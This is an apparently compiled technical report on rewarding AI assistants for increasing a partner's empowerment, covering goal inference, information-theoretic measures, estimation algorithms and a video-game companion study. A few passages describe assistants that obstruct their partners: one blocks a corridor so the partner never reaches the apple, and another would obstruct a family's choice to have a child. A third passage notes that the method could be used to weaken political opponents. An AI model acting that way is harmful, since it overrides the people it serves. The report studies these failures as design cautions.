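# Social intrinsic motivation: artificial agents rewarded for empowering their partners

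## What is social intrinsic motivation?

Social intrinsic motivation is a way of designing artificial agents in which an agent earns reward for some feature of its relation to another agent, rather than for finishing an assigned task. Researchers use the phrase for several rewards. In the one most relevant to assistance, an assistant agent earns reward when its partner (a person or another program) becomes more able to affect what happens next.

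*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) gives a small example. A wall with a door divides a grid. The partner starts on the left. The assistant starts on the right, where there is also an apple and a switch that holds the door open while the assistant stands on it. The assistant earns more reward when the partner could reach more different situations over the next several moves. Nothing in its training marks the apple as the partner's goal. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, it learns to walk to the switch and stay there, because an open door gives the partner more places to go. The partner then walks through and takes the apple.

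### Agents, rewards and games

An agent, in this field, is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. The state is the description of that situation at one moment. In the door grid it consists of both agents' positions, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there. After each action the environment moves to a new state, often with some element of chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error search for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write the thing to maximise as the expected value of

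$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.7$ a reward three steps away keeps about a third of its value. At $\gamma = 0.1$ it keeps a thousandth. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried both values in the door grid, and the assistant opened the door only when it gave the future enough weight.

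With more than one agent, the usual model is a Markov game. All $N$ agents act in one environment, and the next state depends on the current state and everyone's actions, with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$. Each agent has its own reward function and discount factor. The rewards may coincide, as in a team, or conflict, as in chess. One agent's reward may also be defined in terms of another agent, as it is here. The partner's reward comes from the apple, and the assistant's comes from a calculation about the partner.

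A common simplification is to treat the partner as part of the environment. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) includes the changes a person causes in how the environment moves from state to state, so the assistant faces an ordinary single-agent problem. This fits best when the person's behavior is stable. If the person adapts to the assistant, the assistant's environment changes while it is still learning about it.

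### Where the word "intrinsic" comes from

Most reinforcement learning uses extrinsic rewards, which an expert defines for a particular task, such as the score in a game or the distance left to a target. Learning is difficult when these rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that Aubret and colleagues use as an example, the player gets no reward until it finds an object or reaches an exit, and an agent that presses buttons at random rarely does either. An intrinsic reward is one that the agent can compute from its own interaction with its surroundings, whatever the task. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual division of intrinsic rewards into curiosity, which rewards things like surprise and novelty, and competence or control. Empowerment, which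 is roughly how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes, belongs with control.

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. Aubret and colleagues give the example of a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting, while a classmate does it for the grade. Only the first student is intrinsically motivated. The best-known theory behind the distinction is Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs. *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child* (Ogino, Nishikawa and Asada, 2013) describes autonomy as the sense that one's behaviour agrees with what one approves of, competence as coming from achieving the results one expected or desired, and relatedness as the sense of a close relationship with others.

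Modellers have studied competence more than the other two needs. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) starts from a breakdown of the need into four parts: noticing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing a task well, and becoming more capable. It then looks for existing reward functions that fit each part. Empowerment appears under skill use, in a system that comes to favour the skills that have given it the most control from its current state. A reward for partner empowerment therefore applies a measure of an agent's own competence to its partner. The calculation doesn't involve relatedness, although relatedness sounds like the social need of the three.

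Computational models keep one feature of the psychological concept, independence from any particular task. Many in the field accept Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan's criterion that an intrinsic reward compares pieces of information without regard to what they mean. By this criterion, a robot's reward for a full battery is extrinsic, even though the robot reads the charge from a sensor inside its own body, because somebody has decided that the reading stands for energy and that energy is good.

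The model leaves out much of the psychology. Ryan and Deci explain intrinsic motivation partly through fun and challenge, but Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that neither can be programmed directly because the literature has no agreed account of them. Most robots also have no counterpart to autonomy in the psychological sense, a drive to stay in control of one's own life. Scheunemann and colleagues concede that a motivation a person installs in a robot is "actually extrinsic", so the model reproduces the behaviour of an intrinsically motivated organism rather than the motivation itself. It also relies on an assumption, which Lintunen and colleagues state explicitly, that maximising a single number over time can express any goal.

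### Three rewards under one name

Some researchers mean a reward for influencing others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for changing what other agents do, relative to what they would have done if it had acted differently. Van der Heiden and colleagues use the phrase "social intrinsic motivation" for a reward based on the *potential* influence of one agent's actions on another's. They add it to a team's ordinary reward to keep its members responsive to each other. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) targets other agents' beliefs instead of their actions. Rewarding influence helped agents cooperate in the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, but they note that an agent may also influence another in a non-cooperative way. *Intrinsic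 Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that collect reward for control over each other by exchanging arbitrary messages, without producing useful collective behaviour.

Others use the term to mean a reward for understanding or relating to someone. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulated a psychology experiment in which two players move around a circle and feel a buzz whenever they cross the other player, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that moves with the other player at a constant distance. Both players feel the buzz only when they meet each other, so it takes some back-and-forth to tell a partner from an object or a shadow. A reward for curiosity alone did not lead the simulated agents to favour interacting with each other, but rewards for reciprocal understanding did. The paper tested several of these, including one for imitating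 and being imitated.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, reward an agent simply for keeping others in view. This reward grows when the agent's task reward falls or when it predicts the others' actions badly. They reason that an agent cannot learn to predict what it never sees. In their tests, agents with this reward met others more often and predicted them better, whereas adding a prediction exercise alone did not increase the meetings. Ogino and colleagues model relatedness as a separate variable, a score that rises while a virtual infant's emotional state matches a caregiver's and fades otherwise. Like real infants, the virtual infant reacted badly when the human experimenter's face suddenly went blank.

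None of these rewards depends on what the partner is able to achieve. Two agents that only imitate each other could do very well by Fernando and colleagues' standards. A reward for *empowering* the partner goes up only when the partner's own actions can make more of a difference. Du and colleagues built assistants around this idea, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes the aim as agents with an intrinsic motivation to assist. It compares them to a good parent, who equips a child to make its own decisions rather than prescribing the best outcome. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a closely related measure they call choice, which is the number or spread of situations the partner can reach.

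The rest of this report covers rewards for empowering a partner. Papers on this topic don't yet use terms consistently. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, uses "assistance empowerment" to mean an increase in an agent's own influence on others, which is nearly the reverse of what Du and colleagues mean by assistance.

### Why not work out what the partner wants?

The obvious way to help someone is to find out what they want and help with that. This is goal inference, and it is the main rival to everything above. Its standard technique, inverse reinforcement learning, runs the usual problem backwards: it starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. In a simple version the assistant keeps a list of candidate goals with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities whenever the person acts:

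$$P(g \mid a, s) \propto P(a \mid g, s)\, P(g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the estimated probability of goal $g$ before the action, and $P(a \mid g, s)$ is the probability that a person with that goal would take action $a$ in state $s$. To model this second probability, researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones.

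Either quantity can be wrong. People may depart from noisy rationality in ways the model does not capture, which leads the assistant to misread good evidence. The list of goals may also be incomplete, which is worse. If the person's goal is missing from the list, its prior probability is zero and no evidence can raise it, so the assistant assigns all the probability to goals the person does not have.

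Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that controls four doors. A person is heading for door C, but the robot infers B and opens only that one. A robot that aimed to increase the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because the person does not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. This robot does not need to infer where the person wants to go, but it does need information about the person's size and where each door leads. The approach therefore requires a model of what people can do instead of what they want, which is probably easier to get right in many physical settings.

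Franzmeyer and colleagues give other reasons to look for an alternative: human goals can be ambiguous or even contradictory, expert demonstrations are hard to collect at scale, and in complex environments many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that people may not know their goals or may change them, and that optimising a slightly wrong reward can do real harm. Even an agent that infers the goal correctly still has to choose how to help. Du and colleagues imagine a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Both achieve the goal, but only clearing the path lets the person get there by their own actions.

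The argument for empowerment is that some intermediate aims, such as staying alive and having access to resources, are useful for almost any final goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues speculate that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general of these aims, so supporting it is a sensible default for an assistant that knows nothing about its partner's preferences. This argument is about averages over many possible goals, and they acknowledge that it offers no guarantee in the worst case. Du and colleagues found that goal inference works better when the list of possible goals is short and correct.

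### What the designer still decides

Researchers often describe these assistants as learning without supervision or external reward. That is a fair description with respect to the task, but the designer makes several decisions before learning begins.

The designer has to choose whose empowerment counts. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) treats this as a free choice, since the same mathematics yields egoistic behaviour if an agent maximises its own empowerment and altruistic behaviour if it maximises another's. An agent can just as easily be made to minimise another's empowerment, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions that such a tool could be used against political opponents. The designer also has to tell the assistant which part of the world is the partner. Fernando and colleagues criticise earlier simulations of their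 circle experiment for assuming an oracle that already knows when another agent is present. Work on partner empowerment generally makes that assumption. The assistant in the door grid, for example, receives the partner's position at every step.

The assistant's behaviour also depends on its horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it measures the partner's options. In a second grid from Franzmeyer and colleagues, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a narrow corridor. An assistant with a long horizon keeps out of the way. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant blocks the corridor's entrance and the partner never gets the apple, because a dead end offers few moves and the assistant earns more reward by keeping the partner out of such places.

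The designer must also choose which features of the world to include in the state, which means deciding beforehand which differences matter to the partner. Suppose that an assistant can either unlock four rooms for someone or hand them a lamp with a hundred brightness settings. If the state includes the lamp's brightness, the lamp offers far more distinct outcomes than the rooms do, so an assistant that simply counts outcomes would choose the lamp, whatever those outcomes mean to the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a more serious example, in which a family has fewer choices of holiday destination after having a child. An assistant that measured options by travel destinations would have reason to obstruct the decision to have the child.

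## How is empowerment measured?

Empowerment uses the mathematics of information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to calculate how much information a noisy line can carry. The partner's actions correspond to the message, the world to the line, and the situation some steps later to the received signal. If someone could infer a lot about the partner's actions from the later situation alone, those actions must have made a lot of difference.

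### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A position that is equally likely to be any of three cells has $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and a position that the observer already knows has none.

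Learning one thing can reduce uncertainty about another. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, after someone learns $X$. Mutual information is the amount by which the uncertainty has fallen:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so an observer can learn as much about the actions from a later state as about the state from the actions. Aubret and colleagues explain the second form in terms of control. Its first term grows with the variety of things the agent might do, and its second term shrinks as the agent becomes more certain where each one leads.

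A channel is a rule that gives the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each output for each input. Mutual information depends on this rule and also on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity depends on the rule alone, because it assumes the best possible mix of inputs:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

### From capacity to empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, were looking for something that a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank have in common, and they settled on having more options. Their model was the board game Othello, where players with more available moves tend to do better. But a count of available actions is a poor measure of control, since different actions may have the same result and one action may have several. They therefore let the agent choose any sequence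 of $n$ actions, whatever it would normally do, and asked how much information about the sequence could show up in its sensors afterwards:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the starting state and $S_n$ is what the agent senses after $n$ steps. The 2005 formula doesn't include $s$. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) added it in *Keep Your Options Open*, and it can greatly change the result. Suppose each of two buttons opens one of two doors, and the wiring is swapped half the time. Averaged over both wirings, each button is equally likely to open either door, so the capacity is zero. If the wiring is known, the capacity is 1 bit for either wiring. An assistant that doesn't know the wiring could conclude that its partner is helpless even though the partner can see which button opens which door.

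The original definition of empowerment uses the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. They also placed an agent in a grid with a box it could push. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) report in *Empowerment — An Introduction* that the agent's five-step empowerment was higher near the box when the agent could sense it. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same in every cell, as if there were no box. Work on assistants usually replaces the partner's sensors with the state in the assistant's model, so it counts effects the partner may never notice.

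### A door at the end of a row

In a deterministic world each action sequence has exactly one result. Someone who knows the sequence therefore has no uncertainty about the final state, so $H(S_n \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is just $H(S_n)$. Entropy is largest when all the possible values are equally likely, which gives

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of states reachable in } n \text{ steps})$$

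For example, the partner could start in the middle of a row of three cells, with a door at the right end that leads to two more cells. At each step the partner can move left, move right or stay, and moving into a wall leaves it where it is. The state is the cell where the partner ends up.

| Steps ahead | Door closed | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits |
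| 3 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |

An assistant that looks one step ahead has no reason to open the door. With a two-step horizon, opening it adds 0.42 bits to the partner's empowerment, and with a three-step horizon it adds 0.74. The fourth reachable cell adds more than the fifth because empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so doubling that number always adds one bit.

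Empowerment increases with a longer horizon, but the gains soon get smaller. On an open grid where an agent can move in four directions or stay, it can reach 5 cells within one step, 61 within five and 221 within ten, so its empowerment is 2.32, 5.93 and 7.79 bits. Klyubin and colleagues (2008) point out that empowerment jumps when something the agent can manipulate comes within reach. In the first maze they studied, a ten-by-ten grid with internal walls, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most enclosed cells to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the best connected.

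A horizon can also be too long. Given enough steps, an agent can get from any cell of the maze to any other, so every cell has the same empowerment. In the row of five cells with the door open, this happens at four steps, when every cell scores 2.32 bits. An assistant would still have a reason to open the door, but no reason to prefer one cell over another for its partner.

### Noise and habit

Now suppose that the partner has two buttons, one for each of two lamps, and that 10% of the time the wrong lamp lights. If the partner presses both buttons equally often, the uncertainty about which lamp lights is 1 bit. Someone who knows which button the partner pressed is still unsure whether it worked, and that uncertainty is

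$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The capacity is the remaining 0.53 bits, so a failure rate of one in ten removes nearly half of the partner's empowerment. The loss depends on what happens when a press fails. If a failed press lit neither lamp, the failure would be visible and the capacity would be 0.9 bits. If the wrong lamp lit *every* time, the capacity would be a full bit, because the lamp would still reveal which button the partner had pressed, and empowerment doesn't depend on whether the lamp matches the button's label.

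Because the definition takes a maximum, empowerment depends on what a partner could do rather than what it does. If a partner in the row of cells always moves right, its actions are known in advance, so the outcome gives no information about them. The mutual information between its actions and the later state is therefore zero, but with the door open, its two-step empowerment is still 2 bits. A partner who picks at random among the nine possible two-step sequences achieves 1.89 bits. This is below the maximum because the outcomes are not equally likely: three sequences end in each of the two leftmost cells, two end in the third cell, and only one goes through the door. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the maximum "potential empowerment" and the amount that a particular way of acting achieves "effective empowerment".

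Records of past behaviour can also contain correlations that aren't causal. People who carry umbrellas are often found on wet streets, but umbrellas don't make streets wet. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, where $p(s' \mid a)$ is the probability of ending up in state $s'$ if someone set the action to $a$ independently of everything else. An assistant that has only watched its partner needs a causal model or experiments to calculate this probability.

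### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

When the world is noisy, the best mix of actions is rarely obvious. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto independently published the standard method for finding it in 1972. Salge and colleagues describe one form of the method as follows.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability $p(a)$. Other starting values also work as long as none is zero, because a sequence that starts at zero stays there.
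2. Work out how likely each final state is under this mix, $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\, p(s' \mid a)$.
3. For each sequence, calculate how far its results stand out from the mix:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}$$

4. Multiply each $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. (With natural logarithms the multiplier is $e^{d(a)}$.)
5. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities. The average of $d(a)$ under the current mix is the estimate of empowerment, and the loop ends when this estimate stops changing noticeably.

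The row of cells gives an example in which the assistant's own behaviour is the source of the noise. In a Markov game, the partner's channel depends on what the assistant does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, deal with this by averaging over the assistant's policy $\pi_r$:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_h) = \sum_{a_r} \pi_r(a_r \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)$$

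where $a_h$ is the partner's action and $a_r$ the assistant's. Suppose that the assistant holds the door open only half the time. Over two steps the partner can aim for any of the three cells on its own side and be certain of getting there, or it can try the door, which puts it beyond the door half the time and leaves it in the third cell otherwise. Sequences with identical results add nothing, so one of each kind is enough.

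| Partner's plan | Starting probability | First $d(a)$, bits | Probability after one pass | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End in cell 1 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| End in cell 2 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 0.308 | 0.308 |
| End in cell 3 | 0.250 | 1.42 | 0.206 | 0.231 |
| Try the door | 0.250 | 1.21 | 0.178 | 0.154 |

The first estimate is 1.66 bits, and the second is within 0.002 bits of the final value, 1.70. Probability moves away from the two plans whose results an observer might confuse. At the end, $d(a)$ is 1.70 for all four plans, so shifting probability from one to another would gain nothing. Replacing a closed door with one that opens half the time adds 0.12 bits, and making it open every time adds another 0.30, so an assistant that maximises its partner's empowerment has a strong reason to be predictable.

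The method needs a complete table of $p(s' \mid a)$, which grows exponentially with the horizon. Five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and almost ten million over ten. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment, extends those from their endpoints, and prunes again. This makes longer horizons feasible, but the pruning can discard the first half of a sequence that would have increased empowerment later.

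### Large and continuous worlds

Most physical quantities are continuous, so without noise a partner's empowerment could be infinite. For example, if the partner could set a dial to any real number and read it back exactly, the dial could carry unlimited information. Noise prevents this by making nearby results hard to tell apart. In a simulation without natural noise, the designer has to choose a noise level, which determines how different two outcomes must be to count as distinct.

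The crudest way to measure empowerment over a continuous range is to divide the range into bins. Salge and colleagues show that this can create empowerment that isn't there. For example, if positions on a line are rounded to the nearest whole number, an agent that can move 0.2 in either direction can reach two bins from 1.5 but only one from 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. If the bins are very fine and there are few samples, nearly every action seems to have a unique result, so all states look equally empowering.

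A sampling method by Tobias Jung and colleagues avoids the bins. The program draws simulated results for each action, estimates $d(a)$ as an average over the draws, and then runs the Blahut–Arimoto loop as before. The model must not only generate results but also compute how probable each result would have been under every other action. Jung and colleagues assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to make that possible. Their applications were too slow to run on a robot in real time.

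Variational methods turn the calculation into a learning problem. They start from the second form of mutual information, $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$, in which the hard part is knowing how likely each action was given the result. A neural network $q(a \mid s')$ learns to guess the action from the result, and its guesses give a lower bound:

$$I(A; S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(a \mid s')\right]$$

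The two sides are equal only if the network's probabilities are exactly right. With the two lamps and the 10% failure rate, a network that assigns 90% to the obvious button gives the true value of 0.53 bits. An overconfident network that assigns it 99% gives an estimate of 0.32, and one that has learned nothing gives zero. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* traces the bound to David Barber and Felix Agakov and describes later work that used it with deep networks. These methods scale much better than tables and don't need a Gaussian world. But a low estimate may mean either that the partner has little control or that the network is bad at guessing. An assistant that compares two situations by this estimate could choose the one that is easier for the network to learn.

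The fastest approach assumes that the final state depends linearly on the actions, with Gaussian noise added, and that the actions have a limited budget of strength $P$. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of empowerment in the continuous domain*, took this route. The matrix that links actions to results can come from known equations or from a regression on samples. A standard matrix decomposition then splits the problem into independent directions, each with a gain $\sigma_i$ that says how strongly effort in that direction moves the state compared with the noise:

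$$\mathcal{E}(s) \approx \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\ \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 \left(1 + \sigma_i^2 P_i\right)$$

The rule for dividing the budget is called water-filling. It puts effort first into the direction with the highest gain. Returns there diminish, and once the next unit of effort would return as much in a second direction, the rule splits the remaining effort between the two. It adds further directions in the same way.

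The size of the budget can change which state scores higher. Compare a state with one responsive direction, where $\sigma^2 = 4$, and a state with two, where each has $\sigma^2 = 2$. With a budget of 0.5, the first state scores higher, at 0.79 bits against 0.58. With a budget of 4, the second scores higher, at 2.32 bits against 2.04. Salge and colleagues saw such a reversal in a simulated pendulum that moved to increase its own empowerment. With a weak motor, it typically swung up and balanced upright, but with a strong one it stayed hanging at the bottom. An assistant that overestimates its partner's strength could similarly favor the wrong state.

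*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) derives the linear form for any smooth system by assuming that the actions are weak. It traces how a small push at each moment affects later states, then applies water-filling to the result. A controller built this way balanced inverted pendulums with no reward for doing so. But the linear assumption fits badly where an option appears suddenly. A linear model of small movements in the middle of a room can't distinguish an open door from a closed one, which an assistant needs to do. The project page *latent gce* describes a compromise that learns a compressed description of states and action sequences in which the dynamics are close to linear, and applies water-filling there. This method reportedly needs less data than variational methods and trains more stably. It also works from images. Its estimates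 are good only if the compression preserves the differences that matter to the partner.

### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

The 2005 definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent commits to a sequence of actions and carries it out without observing anything along the way. People don't usually act this way. In the example of the two buttons with uncertain wiring, suppose the wires settle into place only after the partner has started walking towards the buttons. If the partner must choose a button in advance, it has no influence over which door opens, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If it can look at the wires first, it can open either door, so its *closed-loop* empowerment is 1 bit.

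In the closed-loop version the partner chooses among plans that say how to respond to whatever happens. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it with directed information, a form of mutual information that respects the order of events:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{closed}}(s) = \max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Each term measures the information the actions so far give about the next state, beyond what the earlier states already gave. The maximum is over all policies that can respond to the past but not to the future. These include policies that ignore observations, so the closed-loop value is at least the open-loop value. It is at most $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$, the value when every action at every step has a distinguishable effect.

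This formula also measures the entire course of events, while the 2005 definition measures only the final state. In a deterministic world, it gives the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. In the row of cells, the partner has seven distinct two-step trajectories when the door is closed and eight when it is open. Opening the door raises empowerment from 2.81 bits to 3, a gain of 0.19, compared with 0.42 under the 2005 definition. The gain is smaller because moving between familiar cells already produces many different trajectories, so new places matter less.

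Nearly all the early work used the open-loop version because it is much simpler to compute. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, though they noted that Philippe Capdepuy had already found an example where feedback increased empowerment. Their guess is probably right for a deterministic grid, where there is nothing to react to, but it is harder to defend when a person works alongside a machine that is still learning.

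### What high empowerment indicates

Early experiments found that empowered positions in a maze tend to be central ones, with short average distances to everywhere else. The link was only a correlation, and it failed when something important lay beyond the horizon. Ji and colleagues have now proved a version of it. They work with closed-loop plans, which they call skills, and replace the fixed horizon with a random stopping time, so that a discount factor sets how far ahead the measure looks. Their main theorem concerns the set $\mathcal{P}(s)$ of all distributions over future states that an agent starting at $s$ can bring about:

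$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ measures how badly a forecast $q$ fits when the truth is $p$; $d(a)$ in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is one example. Empowerment equals the smallest worst-case error a forecaster can achieve with a single forecast, made without knowing what the agent intends to do. Geometrically, it is the radius of the set of futures the agent can choose between.

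Empowerment is highest where the agent has the most possibilities open to it, which need not be the middle of the map. In one grid, the agent could pick up a key that unlocked part of the room. Under a policy that maximised potential empowerment, it fetched the key first and then stood in the middle. In another grid, a wall with a narrow opening divided the space. With a short horizon, the most empowered places were the opening and the centre of each side, while with a long horizon empowerment was concentrated around the opening. Ji and colleagues explain this by showing that, in discrete worlds, empowerment measures how much sooner an agent reaches a future state by sticking to one skill than by picking a new skill at random on each attempt. Empowerment is high at the opening because committing to a direction there saves a lot of time.

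They also give the first precise support for the idea that empowerment prepares an agent for goals it doesn't yet have. Suppose that every state in a finite world receives a random reward, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The agent then learns the rewards and uses whichever of its skills earns the most. Its average reward is at least about half of the mutual information between its skills and its future states, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). This gives an assistant a reason to put a partner with unknown goals in an empowered state, provided the partner can actually carry out the skills.

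The guarantee is only a lower bound, and raising it doesn't ensure a better result. Ji and colleagues construct one starting state from which an agent can reliably reach either of two places, and another from which it can reach any of three, less reliably. The agent has more empowerment in the first state but earns more on average from the second. In continuous worlds the guarantee no longer holds. An agent may have any number of distinguishable skills that all end very close together, which makes its empowerment arbitrarily large, while any smoothly varying reward is almost the same for all of them. The guarantee also fails when rewards favour some states over others, because the agent may have great control over things that carry no reward.

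Their experiments all use small grids, and they know of no method that maximises potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments. The methods that do scale, including several assistance methods listed by Ji and colleagues, maximise effective empowerment or something close to it.

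## What does an agent do when it plans for its partner's empowerment?

An assistant that knows the rules of a small world can calculate its partner's empowerment without training. For each action it could take, it predicts the states that might follow, computes the partner's empowerment in each, and averages the results, weighted by probability. It then takes the action with the highest average and repeats the process on its next turn.

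Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, whether or not it ever does it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, although it never jumps because the fall would leave it with fewer options. An assistant that plans for its partner's empowerment likewise protects options that the partner may never use.

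### Coupled empowerment maximisation

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), used this kind of planning for a companion in a video game. (An NPC, or non-player character, is any character that the game controls.) Most game companions follow scripts and behave badly in situations that the script's author did not foresee. A good companion should keep the player alive, help without getting in the way, and stay alive itself so that it can go on helping. Coupled empowerment maximisation includes no explicit instruction to do any of this. In state $s$, the companion picks the action $a$ with the highest weighted sum of three expected values:

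$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left( \alpha_P\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^P]_a + \alpha_T\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^T]_a + \alpha_C\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}^C]_a \right)$$

| Term | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player empowerment, $\mathcal{E}^P$ | Player | Player | 0.5 |
| Transfer empowerment, $\mathcal{E}^T$ | Companion | Player | 0.3 |
| Companion empowerment, $\mathcal{E}^C$ | Companion | Companion | 0.2 |

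The transfer term measures how much the companion could affect what the player perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues included it to keep the companion within reach of the player. They found the weights by experiment, looking for one setting that worked in every scene. The companion can't know what the player will do next, so it uses expected values, treating all of the player's actions as equally likely.

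The test bed was a simple dungeon game in which the player moves through rooms and corridors towards a goal and fights enemies on the way. On each turn a character can take a step, shoot in the direction it faces, or do nothing. Enemies chase or shoot the closest opponent. Each character senses its own position, direction and health, and any other characters within two cells. The companion looked two of its own actions ahead.

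In the first scene, an enemy was about to shoot the player, and the companion killed the enemy, even when the enemy was no threat to the companion. A dead player has no empowerment, so preventing the death raised the score. At first, the companion reacted only when its lookahead was longer than the player's remaining health. In this game, as in many others, an injured character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies, so a short lookahead shows no loss from a single hit.

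Guckelsberger and colleagues corrected this by changing the model so that a character's actions more often have no effect as its health falls. For example, a player on open floor who can stay put or step in any of four directions has a one-step empowerment of 2.32 bits at full health. At half health, each step fails half the time, and empowerment falls to 1 bit. With this change, the companion protected the player from injuries as well as death.

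All of this evidence is qualitative. Guckelsberger and colleagues built a few scenes by hand, watched what the companion did and published videos. The paper includes maps of the empowerment values the companion computed, but it doesn't report how often the player won or survived, or compare the companion with a scripted one. No human players rated it. The scenes show that one rule can produce several kinds of helpful behaviour, but they don't show that it does so reliably.

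### What each term contributes

Without the player term, the companion doesn't defend the player. The paper explains that the companion's sensors don't detect events that affect only the player. But the transfer term also uses the player's sensors, so this explanation is complete only if the transfer weight is also zero.

The transfer term makes the companion follow the player. In another scene, the player walks from one room to the next through a narrow corridor. The companion's own empowerment is low in the corridor because many sequences of moves end in the same few cells. If it considered only its own empowerment, it would go to the middle of its room and stay there. The player term doesn't help once the player is far away, because the companion can't change the player's options within its lookahead. With a transfer weight of at least 0.3 and the other weights at their usual values, the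 companion followed the player through the corridor.

The player term also affects how the companion follows. If the companion stands directly next to the player, it blocks one of the player's moves and so lowers the player's empowerment. It therefore preferred the cells diagonal to the player, where it could stay close without blocking a move.

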